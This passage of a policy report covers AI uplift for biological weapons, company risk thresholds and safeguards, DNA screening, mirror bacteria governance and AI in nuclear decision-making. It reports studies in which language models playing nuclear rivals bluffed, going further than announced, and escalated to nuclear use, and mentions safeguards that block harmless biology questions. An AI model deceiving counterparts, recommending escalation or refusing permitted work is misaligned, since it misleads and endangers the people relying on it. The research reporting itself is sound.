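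An AI model cannot supply a living organism or a laboratory, and the sceptics think these, along with skill, are still the real obstacles. Models also have trouble with some of the work done on a computer. The UK's AI Security Institute found that they had become better at biology questions but still had trouble designing a plasmid, a small ring of DNA, from start to finish. EconoTimes' *MI5 Warns AI Could Change Biological Weapons Threat as UK Assesses Risks* (2026) reported this in October, a week after the head of MI5, the British security service, warned that AI could change the threat from biological weapons.

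Jia, Bostock and Mak reply in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (2026) that the sceptics treat very different skills as one. Handling liquids and keeping equipment sterile takes days to learn with a teacher and weeks without one, while diagnosing a failure that nobody has written about takes years to learn. They point out that 7,500 students a year, some still at school, take part in iGEM, a competition to engineer living organisms. They think the simplest ways to misuse biology need only the basic skills.

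Both sides can cite the trial. More than half of the people without AI learned to grow cells, which the researchers had expected to be difficult. This supports Jia and colleagues. But hardly anyone completed the whole sequence, and each step is another chance to fail. Aum's virologist had far more training than an iGEM student and still failed with bacteria. The claim that basic skills are enough therefore needs better evidence than the number of people who have them.

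A different reply is that models are beginning to do the work as well as give advice. AI agents can now run some biological design software on their own, according to GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*. This gives more people access to the software and lets experts test far more designs. In some early projects, AI plans the experiments and people carry them out. If robotic laboratories take over the bench work too, a shortage of people with laboratory skills will matter much less. That is still a forecast, and the owners of robotic laboratories could check their customers and refuse suspicious work.

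Novices may be the wrong people to study, because Aum had money, time and staff with scientific training. A model that barely helps a novice might help such a group a lot, since its members would know what to ask and could recognise a bad answer. No published trial has tested this in a laboratory. Forecasters also seem to regard novices' skill as only part of the risk. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, they said that if a future trial found a fivefold uplift, the chance of a human-caused outbreak would only double.

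### How developers rate their own models

AI companies have to decide what to release before the science is settled. Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological risk. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could replace the experts whose shortage limits the development of new weapons.

In June 2026 Anthropic judged that its model Mythos 5 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2. It called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models", and thought that without safeguards Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced groups. Aum fits that description better than the novices in the trial do. Anthropic gave Mythos 5.1 the same rating in September, again with some uncertainty, and Opus 5 also has that rating.

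The top two levels on OpenAI's separate scale are High and Critical. In July 2025 OpenAI began treating one of its products as High in biology as a precaution, without firm proof that the product could help a novice make a weapon. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) rates GPT-6 Astra as Critical in cybersecurity, but that rating does not apply to biology. The companies define their levels differently, so their ratings are hard to compare.

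The CB-1 rating can be consistent with the laboratory trial, because the models Anthropic rated are about a year newer than those in the trial and a cautious company will assume a danger before anyone has demonstrated it. The evidence behind the ratings includes experts' attempts to get dangerous help from a model. For Mythos Preview, in April 2026, Anthropic also ran two uplift trials, one on virology protocols and one on a catastrophic scenario.

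Companies also rate the danger of their own models. They have a commercial reason to give a low rating, since a high one brings restrictions, though a high rating can also advertise a model's power. MCNAIR, a group that reviewed the rating of Mythos 5.1, noted that Anthropic's newest automated test for CB-2 dated from May. It urged the company to develop new tests with outsiders, run more of them with human participants, and allow independent assessments.

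Of the two thresholds, the one for help with developing new weapons is more relevant to existential risk. Chemical weapons do not spread from person to person, so even a much more competent attack than Aum's would have been local, and humanity has survived every known contagious disease. Anthropic is least sure of its judgement about help with new weapons.

### Safeguards on the models

Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests. They also run classifiers, separate programs that monitor conversations and block those that look dangerous. Anthropic sells essentially one model under two names. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong biology safeguards, while organisations doing biomedical research can apply for access to Mythos, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). The safeguards sometimes block harmless questions from biologists.

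Monitoring can reveal misuse as well as prevent it. In September 2026 Anthropic described five cases in which scientists had used its Claude models for worrying biological research. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, points out that the company blocked this work voluntarily and that no legal guardrails exist against such use. The White House accord signed later that month added none. The users were scientists, which is another reason not to judge the danger by novices alone.

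Safeguards on commercial models also help for a limited time, because downloadable models are only months behind and a company cannot monitor a model running on somebody else's computer. Controls on physical materials will therefore matter more as downloadable models improve.

### Screening DNA orders

Most laboratories buy custom-made DNA from specialised companies, and some now have benchtop machines that print it. Screening means checking who the customer is and comparing the order with a list of sequences linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins. It works no matter how good the customer's AI is, because the AI cannot supply the DNA.

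DNA screening in the United States was largely voluntary until 5 November 2026, when the White House issued a national policy with penalties. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* (2026) describes the rules. Anyone who receives federal money for life sciences will have to buy synthetic DNA and benchtop machines from certified suppliers. These suppliers must screen orders with an approved program, verify customers, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. The machines may run only jobs that an approved program has authorised. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole institution.

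The policy takes full effect only in October 2027, and it does not bind companies or individuals who use private money. A future president could also rewrite it, though a law would make that harder. Two bipartisan bills before Congress would go further than the policy. The Nuclear Threat Initiative wants Congress to merge them into one law covering every supplier, and major American DNA companies have endorsed legislation for the whole market.

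*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (Wang, 2026) summarises interviews with *Science* in which biologists cautiously welcomed the policy. Drew Endy of Stanford called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress. But he worried that the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which must write the standards and test the screening programs, has a lot to do in a short time and might not get enough money. Kevin Esvelt of MIT said the policy would make DNA harder to misuse and hoped it would lead companies to screen all their customers.

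Companies sell synthetic DNA internationally, so American rules alone are not enough. In *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, Hopkins (2026) reports that Britain, the European Union and New Zealand are working on similar measures. Hopkins thinks foreign suppliers may adopt American standards to keep their American customers, which would be quicker than negotiating a treaty.

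Lists of known dangers are less useful for proteins that nobody has seen before, so Google DeepMind has developed a way to put a hidden mark in AI-designed proteins without impairing their function. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Innovation Enables Responsibility* describes it as a proof of concept.

Sentinel Bio, a foundation that helped to fund the Active Site trial, wants more than 80 per cent of suppliers to screen both orders and customers by 2030, and 90 per cent to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests (Monrad and colleagues, 2026, *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*). Even if the industry met both targets, some suppliers would not screen and some dangerous orders would get through. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University, whom *Science* also interviewed, therefore wants more money for vaccines and for preparing hospitals, which would help against both natural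 and deliberate pandemics.

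## Mirror bacteria, which scientists asked one another not to build

In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* against creating mirror bacteria, which nobody yet knew how to make. Two of them later wrote in Think Global Health that some of the group had spent years working towards making them. Of all the dangers from synthetic biology, mirror bacteria probably come closest to literally threatening human extinction, but as far as anyone knows, no government or company is racing to build them.

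### Left-handed and right-handed molecules

Many molecules come in two mirror-image forms that, like left and right gloves, have the same parts but can't be turned to match each other. Chemists call this property chirality, or handedness. All known life builds its DNA and RNA from "right-handed" units and its proteins from "left-handed" ones (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024, *Confronting risks of mirror life*).

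A mirror bacterium would have the opposite form of every such molecule. On its own, with suitable food, it would grow and divide like its ordinary counterpart. Evolution changes organisms in small steps and could not reverse all these molecules at once, so somebody would have to build a mirror bacterium.

Single mirror molecules are much less worrying because they cannot reproduce. The body breaks them down slowly, so they could be used as long-lasting medicines, and chemists can already produce some of them. The 2024 warning proposed no new restrictions on research into these molecules.

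### Why a mirror bacterium might spread unchecked

Immune systems recognise microbes largely by the shape of their molecules, and a reversed molecule may not fit the receptors that would normally detect it. To make antibodies, the body usually must cut up an invader's proteins and display the pieces. Experiments show that mirror proteins resist being cut up and do not reliably trigger antibodies. Jack Szostak, a Nobel laureate who co-chaired the group behind the warning, predicts in Harvard Magazine's *The Dangers of Mirror Life* (2025) that mirror bacteria would completely or almost completely escape detection by the immune system.

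Bacteria constantly get through small breaks in the skin, gut and lungs, and a healthy immune system clears them. Mirror bacteria might multiply instead. Most disease-causing microbes are adapted to their hosts, which is why a wheat disease does not usually infect people. A mirror bacterium might not need such adaptations if its host's immune system barely responded, so the same organism could threaten people, livestock and crops. Biologists know less about immunity in plants and invertebrates, but it seems to have similar weaknesses.

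A mirror bacterium would also have few natural enemies outdoors. The viruses that kill ordinary bacteria could not infect it, and many microscopic predators and natural antibiotics might not harm it. Its main handicap would be food, because many nutrients have a handedness that would not suit it. But some nutrients have no handedness, and Adamala and colleagues think there are enough of these for common bacteria to grow in many natural environments, including inside hosts.

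An ordinary epidemic usually fades as survivors become immune, but a mirror bacterium established in soil and water could keep infecting people and would also attack their food supply. Adamala and colleagues considered mirror antibiotics, resistant crops and mirror versions of the viruses that kill bacteria. They concluded that these measures might protect some people and places, but nobody could use them throughout the natural world while the bacteria kept evolving.

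The scientists wrote that they could not rule out lethal infections across a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans, but they did not predict human extinction. People with the right medicines and protected farms might survive such infections. Still, the argument for permanent harm is much stronger for mirror bacteria than for the Soviet weapons or Aum's, because a self-reproducing organism could not be recalled once it had spread across the world.

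### Who disputes the danger

Andrew Ellington, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, thinks a mirror bacterium would be at a "gross competitive disadvantage" and would not survive well. He also doubts the value of raising the alarm so early, according to Scientific American's *Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, note that scientists lack significant evidence for judging the threat, especially on how mirror organisms would compete with natural ones.

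For the catastrophe to happen, the organism would have to escape, grow outdoors, infect many species, spread around the world and survive every countermeasure. If these five steps were independent and each had an even chance, the probability of all of them happening would be about 3 per cent. But they are not independent. Reversed handedness is the reason for expecting several of them, so if the first few happened, the rest would become more likely. Ellington's objection is also stronger for soil, where a newcomer has to compete with other microbes, than for the inside of a body, where it would have few competitors.

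Researchers can safely test part of the danger by studying how immune cells react to mirror molecules, but they can't safely release a mirror bacterium to settle the question. Adamala and colleagues called their analysis uncertain and asked for evidence against it. They also reported that most of them had started out sceptical.

### How far off it is

The 2024 group thought that the ability to create mirror life was at least a decade away, and the two members writing in Think Global Health put it at 10 to 30 years. James Smith, another member, told the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours that people estimate the cost at $500 million to $1 billion. A government or a large drug company could afford that, but few terrorist groups could. But Noema's *The Doomsday Organism* quotes George Church of Harvard, who also signed the warning, as saying that somebody "sufficiently mischievous" could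 already start from published work, though they would still be far from finishing.

AI has not visibly changed the estimate. *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Kalra, Nicotra and colleagues, November 2026), a paper from the research institute RAND, again gave ten to 30 years. The range is probably too rough to reflect two years of progress in biology or AI, though taken literally, repeating it moves the date two years later.

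The estimate of how long mirror bacteria would take to build could still be badly wrong. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that AI could fit a century of technological progress into less than ten years, with smaller gains in fields that depend on slow or expensive experiments. Building a new organism depends on such experiments. Suppose it would take 20 years, with 12 for laboratory work and 8 for design and analysis. If AI made the design and analysis ten times faster, the project would still take about 13 years. If robotic laboratories also made the experiments ten times faster, it would take two.

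### How the researchers changed their minds

A group of scientists gave a similar warning in 1992, writing in *Science* that mirror organisms "would have built-in immunity to attack from normal life", according to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*. Funders continued to treat mirror cells as an interesting scientific challenge.

In February 2019, about 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists met in Virginia to suggest exciting, risky projects for the US National Science Foundation. Mirror bacteria were one of their leading ideas, according to *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* (Ornes, 2026). That year the foundation awarded $3 million to researchers who wanted to "design, construct, and safely deploy synthetic mirror cells". Ornes reports that in 2019 the charitable funder Open Philanthropy also began paying for research on biological dangers by Kevin Esvelt of MIT,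 after somebody on its biosecurity team suggested looking into mirror life.

Kate Adamala and Michael Kay, two of the biochemists who had hoped to help create mirror life, signed the warning, according to Asimov Press' *The Dangers of Mirrored Life*. The group recommended against allowing research aimed at creating mirror bacteria, even with built-in safeguards, unless compelling evidence showed that the bacteria would not be extraordinarily dangerous.

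### Statements, funders and one binding rule

Official and scientific bodies mostly agreed. In 2025 a British government roundtable recommended preventing the development of mirror organisms that can reproduce, and UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary worldwide moratorium. Most participants at the first international conference on mirror life, in Paris, thought nobody should create it. Germany's biological safety commission was more reserved, accepting that the risks could be serious but calling for a broad debate.

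The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation and Renaissance Philanthropy also announced that they would not fund research intended to create mirror organisms. In February 2026, a Chinese arms control association and the Nuclear Threat Initiative jointly declared that such organisms should never be created. The UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board called in March for a global forum to define "red lines" well before mirror life becomes feasible.

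None of these statements is legally binding, but a US rule issued in July 2026 binds researchers who take federal money. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bars federal funding for work that makes biological agents dangerously more harmful, and a footnote includes the creation of mirror organisms in that category. Violators can lose federal life sciences funding for up to five years. Universities and companies that receive such funding must also report each year any privately funded work of this kind.

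A company that takes no federal money can ignore the policy, although doing so may affect its chances of getting such money later. The policy states that stopping all such work would require a new law. It generally allows research done only on computers, including the design of new organisms, but sets up a group of officials to monitor how AI is changing biology. The treaty on biological weapons would presumably cover a mirror bacterium built as a weapon, but probably not one that a company built to make drugs.

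### Why no race began

A mirror bacterium would be a very poor weapon for a government because it would harm the country that released it as readily as the enemy. Having one would not protect a country against another country's, so a government would be no worse off if a rival built one first.

Nobody had to give up a quick profit either. The main practical use for mirror bacteria would be producing mirror molecules for medicines, and chemists can make those in other ways. The field was also small enough for its leading researchers to meet, argue and sign the same paper. Smith suggested in 2025 that a newcomer could become their country's leading expert on mirror life policy within weeks or months.

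Scientists had time to act because the warning came before companies and careers depended on the technology. But an early warning was not enough by itself, since one in 1992 came even earlier and changed little. The later warning was based on a detailed technical analysis, and people who had wanted to do the work signed it.

This makes the case encouraging but weak evidence that people can resist a race. Even in Tan's pessimistic model, in which fear of catastrophe stops nobody, states leave a technology alone if the prize is not worth what it takes to deploy it, which is true of mirror bacteria at present. Tan and the more hopeful modellers would both have predicted restraint, so the outcome cannot show which of them is right about AI, where the expected prize is enormous.

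The precedent usually cited is the Asilomar conference of February 1975 on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. Leading researchers had voluntarily paused some experiments the year before. At Asilomar they agreed to resume most of them under precautions that matched the risk, and the feared disasters did not happen. That safety record is weak evidence about mirror bacteria, because recombinant organisms consist of molecules that immune systems and predators can recognise. *Mirror Life*, a sceptical online essay, nevertheless cites it as a reason not to ban research over imagined dangers. Asilomar also differed in that the scientists were deciding how to resume work on a valuable technology safely. Their rules did not restrain the Soviet weapons programme.

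### What could break the restraint

In *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, another RAND study, Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026) write that someone might try to create mirror life because they reject the scientists' warning, think they could control the risk, or assume that mirror life would make a controllable weapon.

The second belief is perhaps the easiest to imagine a respectable company holding. John Glass, a synthetic biologist who signed the warning, told Noema that he could see a future drug company promising mirror life that was completely safe because it could not "run amok". Scientists might design the bacterium to depend on a substance not found in nature. Adamala and colleagues argue that the bacterium could evolve to do without it, or that somebody could deliberately remove the safeguard. Laboratories also have accidents, as Sverdlovsk showed.

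The UN board expects continued progress to make mirror life cheaper and simpler to create, which would let more people try. Much of that progress would come from research that the 2024 group wants to continue. Work on mirror medicines and on artificial cells of ordinary handedness has real benefits, but it also makes a mirror bacterium easier to build, even if everyone obeys the rules.

Suspicion between governments could do more damage, because a state that heard rumours of a secret foreign project might start its own, even if it had little to gain. Kalra and colleagues therefore advise the United States to promise never to develop mirror life, even if it suspects that another country is doing so, and to avoid statements that could start a competition. The Soviet response to Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons suggests that a promise alone may not be enough. Kalra and colleagues also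 want open scientific cooperation, above all with China, and warn that an effort confined to American allies could provoke the rivalry it was meant to prevent.

American policy may make that harder. The July rule that bars funding for mirror organisms also bars funding for life sciences research in "countries of concern", which officials had 120 days to list. If China is on the list, American agencies could not pay for joint safety studies in Chinese laboratories, though the rule does not forbid international collaboration in general.

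Inspectors would also have trouble knowing when to intervene. Kalra and colleagues find few reliable early warning signs, and waiting until the first successful experiment might be too late. The National Academies suggest agreeing on clear technical milestones at which work would pause while scientists weighed the evidence. These milestones would be easiest to agree on now, while no laboratory is close to the first one.

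## AI advice in a nuclear crisis

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a Soviet computer reported that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, and then four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov commanded the bunker south of Moscow where officers checked such warnings. He correctly decided that this one was false and told his superiors so. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) suggests that a satellite's sensors had picked up sunlight reflecting off high clouds above a missile base in Montana.

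Petrov expected an American attack to begin with a huge salvo, so five missiles made no sense to him. The satellites were also new, and he did not completely trust them, according to WGBH's *Stanislav Petrov, the Man Who Saved the World, Dies at 77* (2017). Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm* adds that ground radar, which would have detected real missiles some minutes later, showed nothing unusual. None of these reasons came from the satellite data. But the expectation of a huge salvo was only an assumption about American plans, and it would have misled him if the United States had begun with a small strike.

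Petrov believed that the investigators who later examined his conduct wanted a scapegoat because the Soviet Union had rushed flawed satellites into service. If the satellites were rushed, the false alarm is a small example of rivalry making a country less cautious.

The popular claim that Petrov prevented a nuclear war is probably too strong. The alarm still had to pass through at least three more levels of command, and by some accounts the Soviet Union would have fired only after nuclear weapons had exploded on its territory. But Viktor Surikov, who spent decades building and testing Soviet missiles, said in an interview in Hines, Mishulovich and Shull (1995), *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985*, that the Soviet Union planned to strike first in a crisis because its leaders doubted that their forces could absorb an attack and respond. If he was right, a convincing false alarm could have been disastrous.

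AI could make a government more likely to use the nuclear weapons it already has, even if a person still gives the order. Governments already have thousands of these weapons, so this risk does not require technology to make them easier to build.

### Where AI could influence the decision

In *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, Su, Wan and colleagues (2025) at SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, identify three main uses for AI in nuclear operations. It could look for signs of an attack, help choose and track targets, and analyse information for decision-makers.

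How far governments have gone is mostly secret. In March 2026 the head of US Strategic Command, which runs American nuclear forces, told Congress that AI was "now integral" to the command's mission because it helps to interpret large amounts of data. Daryl Kimball, who directs the Arms Control Association, an American group that favours disarmament, quotes this statement as a sign of danger in *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026). But the statement does not make clear whether AI helps to detect attacks or plan nuclear strikes.

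Kimball warns of automation bias, the tendency of people under stress to trust a computer's advice over their own judgement. Petrov trusted his own judgement instead. An algorithm might give a commander with a few minutes to respond a list of possible counterattacks. The commander could easily choose one without asking what the list left out, so the software would shape the decision even though a person made it.

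Combining many sources into one assessment creates a similar problem. Jack Shanahan, a retired general and the first head of the Pentagon's AI centre, has warned that this "may create false confidence" among leaders. An officer who sees only the combined assessment may not learn that the radar and satellite data conflict, or that one of the sensors is new.

Competition could push governments to use such systems before testing them properly. Su and colleagues note that a state afraid of falling behind might automate more of its nuclear forces. It might also worry more about missing a real attack than about a false alarm, and set its warning system to tolerate more false alarms.

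### Whether AI could make warnings more accurate

AI might also have recognised the 1983 alarm as false. Afterwards, the Soviet Union apparently assigned another satellite to watch the American missile fields from a different angle, so that the same reflection could not trigger both. Engineers also changed the equipment and software to filter out such reflections. AI could quickly compare evidence from different sensors, and Su and colleagues note that faster detection could give leaders more time to respond.

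Even a very accurate system would produce mostly false alarms if real attacks are rare. Suppose a real attack has a one in a million chance of happening on any given day, and the system raises a false alarm once every 10,000 days, or about 27 years. Even if it never missed an attack, about 99 per cent of its alarms would be false. If AI made false alarms ten times rarer, about 91 per cent of the alarms would still be false. Having fewer false alarms would be an improvement, but officers might be quicker to believe one because hardly any of them would have seen a false alarm before. During a crisis, an attack is more likely, so an alarm is more likely to be real, but a false alarm is also more dangerous.

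Developers would also have trouble training and testing such a system. There have been few nuclear crises to learn from, and no country has ever launched a nuclear attack on a nuclear power. An enemy could try to corrupt the training data. AI could probably still help with narrow tasks such as recognising reflections, for which engineers have years of satellite records. It would be harder to trust its judgement on whether an unfamiliar pattern is the start of a war.

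Nor would faster detection necessarily give leaders more time to think. Armed forces could use the extra minutes to prepare a quicker response instead.

### The dead hand

The Soviet Union automated part of the decision to retaliate. Its Perimeter system, which many people call the dead hand, was meant to launch Soviet missiles even if a surprise attack had killed the country's leaders. Blair (1993), in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons*, described how it worked, based on interviews with Russians who had designed and operated it:

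1. In a crisis, the General Staff, the highest military command, activated the system by sending part of the launch codes to a special radio station.
2. Instruments there checked for a loss of contact with the General Staff and for nuclear explosions nearby.
3. If they detected both, the station sent a launch order to communications rockets.
4. The rockets flew over the missile fields for about half an hour and broadcast the order. The missiles could then fire without any action by their own crews.

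Accounts differ on how much people had to do. Blair wrote that a small team carried out mechanical procedures and the rest was automatic. Surikov, whose team had designed a system of sensors to launch the rockets, said in the interview that two senior officials had approved the idea. But Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev rejected it, and the automatic trigger "was never realized". David Hoffman, who wrote a history of the system, told ABC News (*Russia's 'Doomsday Machine' Still Ready for Action?*, 2009) that the final decision was made by officers in a deep bunker, whom he called a "human firewall".

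Surikov knew the design firsthand and his account fits Hoffman's, so the officers in the bunker probably did make the final decision on whether to launch. But the record of Surikov's interview is the interviewer's notes, not a transcript. It is also unclear how much of a safeguard the officers were. Hoffman said that some people thought the officers would stop and deliberate, while others expected them to follow their training and launch.

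The system may have made a mistaken war less likely in one respect. A leader who trusted it did not have to fire on a doubtful warning, because retaliation would follow even if the warning was true and the leader died. Blair told ABC News that, in a sense, the system "made everyone safer" by relieving this pressure. He also considered its continued operation a symptom of grave danger. In 1993 he had warned that the risk of an accidental launch was unknowable but would rise in a crisis. Russian news reports have since described the system as modernised, according to *"Dead Hand" Alive and Modernized?*.

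AI would reduce the danger of a hasty launch if it helped leaders wait for better evidence, but would increase it if it advised them that they had to act within minutes.

### A simulated crisis

Language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, are the most likely source of written analysis and lists of options. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne, a researcher at King's College London, tested how Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash behaved as the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games, and each model also played one against a copy of itself. The 21 games lasted 329 turns in total.

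The two states were fictional. One had better technology but weaker conventional forces, and the other had stronger conventional forces and a leader who tolerated risk. The crises included a test of an alliance, a contest over resources, fear of a first strike and a threat to a government's survival.

In each turn, a model assessed the situation and predicted its rival's next move. It then announced an intended action and separately chose its actual one, so it could bluff. Both sides chose at the same time from a ladder of 30 steps, ranging from complete surrender through diplomacy and conventional fighting to all-out nuclear war. The models saw a description of each step but not its number.

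Payne also included accidents. The program occasionally replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one and disclosed the change only to that model. At least one accident occurred in 86 per cent of the games.

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield, in 95 per cent of the games. In 76 per cent, the crisis escalated to threats of a strategic nuclear attack, which would strike the enemy's homeland. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 twice chose slightly less severe actions that accidents escalated to all-out war.

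Eight of the 30 steps were concessions, from a minimal one to complete surrender, and no model ever chose any of them, even when it was losing. Models sometimes reduced the violence, but the mildest action any of them took was to return to the starting position, which accounted for 6.9 per cent of choices. After one side made a nuclear threat or attack, the other de-escalated only 25 per cent of the time.

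Some models performed very differently when a scenario had a deadline. The wins in this table leave out the games in which a model played itself:

| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline | Games in which it used tactical nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 (100%) | 2 of 6 (33%) | 86% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 (0%) | 6 of 8 (75%) | 64% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 (25%) | 3 of 8 (38%) | 79% |

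GPT-5.2 was usually restrained in games without a deadline, and its rivals came to exploit this. It used tactical nuclear weapons in every game that had a deadline. In one game it held back for 18 turns, then on the last turn chose a wide nuclear campaign that it described as "strictly limited to military targets". An accident escalated the campaign into all-out war.

The rivals' mistakes matter for the use of AI as an analyst. Just before one of GPT-5.2's attacks, Gemini wrote that its opponent's empty threats might be hiding a real strike, but it still predicted only another threat. In a different game, Claude was well ahead with one turn left. It interpreted GPT-5.2's failure to carry out an earlier threat as a sign of weakening resolve, and lost. Both models cited relevant evidence but drew the wrong conclusion from it, and an official who read only their reasoning might have found it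 persuasive.

The models also exploited trust. Claude usually did what it had announced when little was at stake, but at the middle levels of the ladder, which included the first nuclear steps, it went further than it had announced 70 per cent of the time.

Payne suggests that GPT-5.2's training to satisfy human raters gave it a preference for restraint that a deadline could overcome, but an outsider cannot confirm this. The effect of deadlines is also uncertain, because the games with deadlines also used different scenarios, and there were few games. If deadlines made no difference and every game were independent, chance would produce a swing as large as Claude's about 6 per cent of the time, and one as large as GPT-5.2's about as often. The two swings also partly reflect the same games, since three of Claude's four losses under a deadline were to GPT-5.2.

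The design also encouraged aggression, because the models were competing to win and were sometimes told in prompts that an opportunity might not come again. Payne acknowledges that the scenarios were artificial and says nobody proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions. The simulation is better evidence that a model's restraint can depend on the situation than of how often AI advisers would recommend a nuclear attack.

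### A much larger test

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, August 2026) gives a calmer impression. The researchers, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a policy institute in Washington, and the data company Scale AI, asked eight American and Chinese models what real countries should do in 151 scenarios. They varied the country and some of the wording, and put every question to every model five times, producing about 380,000 answers.

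Half of the scenarios (76) were about escalation. In these, a model could recommend no escalation, threatening or using conventional force, or threatening or using nuclear force. The share of answers that chose one of the two nuclear options ranged from 8 per cent for ERNIE to 23 per cent for GLM, both Chinese models. Almost all of these choices were threats. The share that recommended using nuclear weapons was below 2 per cent for every model and zero for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

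However, a model gave the same answer all five times to only 43 per cent of the escalation questions. For 24 per cent, it recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Two advisers who asked the same question could therefore get different recommendations, one a nuclear threat and the other something milder. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most consistent model, but it also recommended nuclear use most often.

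The models' advice varied widely by country. They chose a nuclear option in 31 per cent of answers when advising North Korea and about 10 per cent when advising the United States. This gap may reflect differences in nuclear doctrine rather than bias. Pakistan, for example, threatens early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack. When the prompt included sentences describing a threat to the state's survival and raising the possibility of a strategic strike, three models chose nuclear options significantly more often, by up to 8 percentage points.

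Claude was one of the least forceful models in the escalation scenarios, but it rejected cooperation on arms control more often than five of the other seven models. When Jensen and colleagues repeated a small sample of questions with "None of the above" as an extra choice, models picked it in 14 of 24 arms control answers, and each time they proposed cooperating on certain conditions. The original fixed options may therefore have made some models look less cooperative than they were.

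### Why the results look so different

Part of the difference comes from what the researchers counted. Payne's figure of 95 per cent is the share of games with at least one nuclear attack, whereas the benchmark reports the share of individual answers that chose one. Payne's games averaged about 31 choices each. If each choice had an independent 2 per cent chance of being a nuclear attack, 47 per cent of games would include at least one. With a 10 per cent chance, 96 per cent would. The counting method therefore explains much of the gap, but even at the benchmark's highest rate of nuclear use, the share of games with an attack would be well below Payne's figure.

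The rest probably comes from the situations the models faced. Payne's models played leaders who faced the consequences of their earlier decisions, and one side's escalation gave the other a reason to respond. The benchmark's models gave advice on a single decision, with no opponent or later turns. Payne's ladder also offered many nuclear steps, while the benchmark offered two. The benchmark's mildest option was not to escalate, so it could not test whether a model would make a concession.

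GPT-5.2 was the only model tested in both studies. Stronger models, such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, have since appeared. They may be more careful or more consistent, but neither study can show whether they are.

Both also lack a comparison with people answering the same questions. Jensen and colleagues cite an earlier war game between the United States and China, which had no nuclear options, in which models could be more aggressive than national security experts. No leader has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, but Payne points out that 80 years is a short record and that the prohibition on nuclear use might break under pressure that no leader has faced.

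The benchmark is better evidence of how a model would answer a single question, while Payne's simulation is better evidence of how its advice might change during a crisis. For an adviser, how the advice changes matters at least as much, because a nuclear crisis would involve many decisions, some made against a deadline. Neither study shows that officials would follow the advice.

### Promises to keep humans in control

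Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have promised in some form to keep people in control of nuclear weapons. The exceptions are Israel and North Korea. The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* (2026) collects the statements:

| Country | What it has said |
|---|---|
| United States (May 2026) | It will keep a human "in the loop" for "informing and executing" the president's decisions to begin or end nuclear use |
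| Britain and France (August 2022, with the United States) | They will maintain human control and involvement in all actions critical to informing and carrying out decisions on nuclear use |
| China (November 2024, with the United States) | Humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons |
| Russia (2026) | Human involvement and judgement "play a decisive role" |
| India (February 2026) | Decisions on nuclear weapons "will remain under human control" |
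| Pakistan (in comments to the United Nations) | It supports "meaningful human control" over decisions on nuclear use |

At least on paper, these promises rule out a machine that decides by itself to start a nuclear war. The American, British and French wording also covers the information leading up to a decision. India's and Pakistan's promises refer only to decisions, so they might allow AI to write the warning, rank the options and recommend one, as long as a person approved it.

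A person is "in the loop" if a weapon cannot attack without their approval, and "on the loop" if they can only step in to stop it. The nuclear powers have not agreed on how these terms apply to nuclear operations. They also have not specified which actions a person must control, how much time that person needs or what they have to know about the AI's advice. Russia opposes using "meaningful human control" in international agreements because the phrase has no clear legal definition. The criticism is fair, but Russia's own phrase, "decisive role", is no clearer.

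In July 2026 the Arms Control Association found no active talks between the major nuclear powers on implementing or enforcing the principle. Governments can change their policies, and outsiders would struggle to check the software inside a secret command system. The promises are still useful because they give a government's own officers and legislators a standard to hold it to.

The Arms Control Association's *Addressing the Growing Threats Posed by AI in Nuclear Operations* (2026) calls the principle necessary but "woefully insufficient". Kimball therefore proposes firebreaks, barriers built into command systems to prevent any step towards nuclear use without human approval. AI used to detect incoming missiles would have no physical connection to launch controls. Governments would also not use AI to choose targets for nuclear war plans or suggest new ones during a war.

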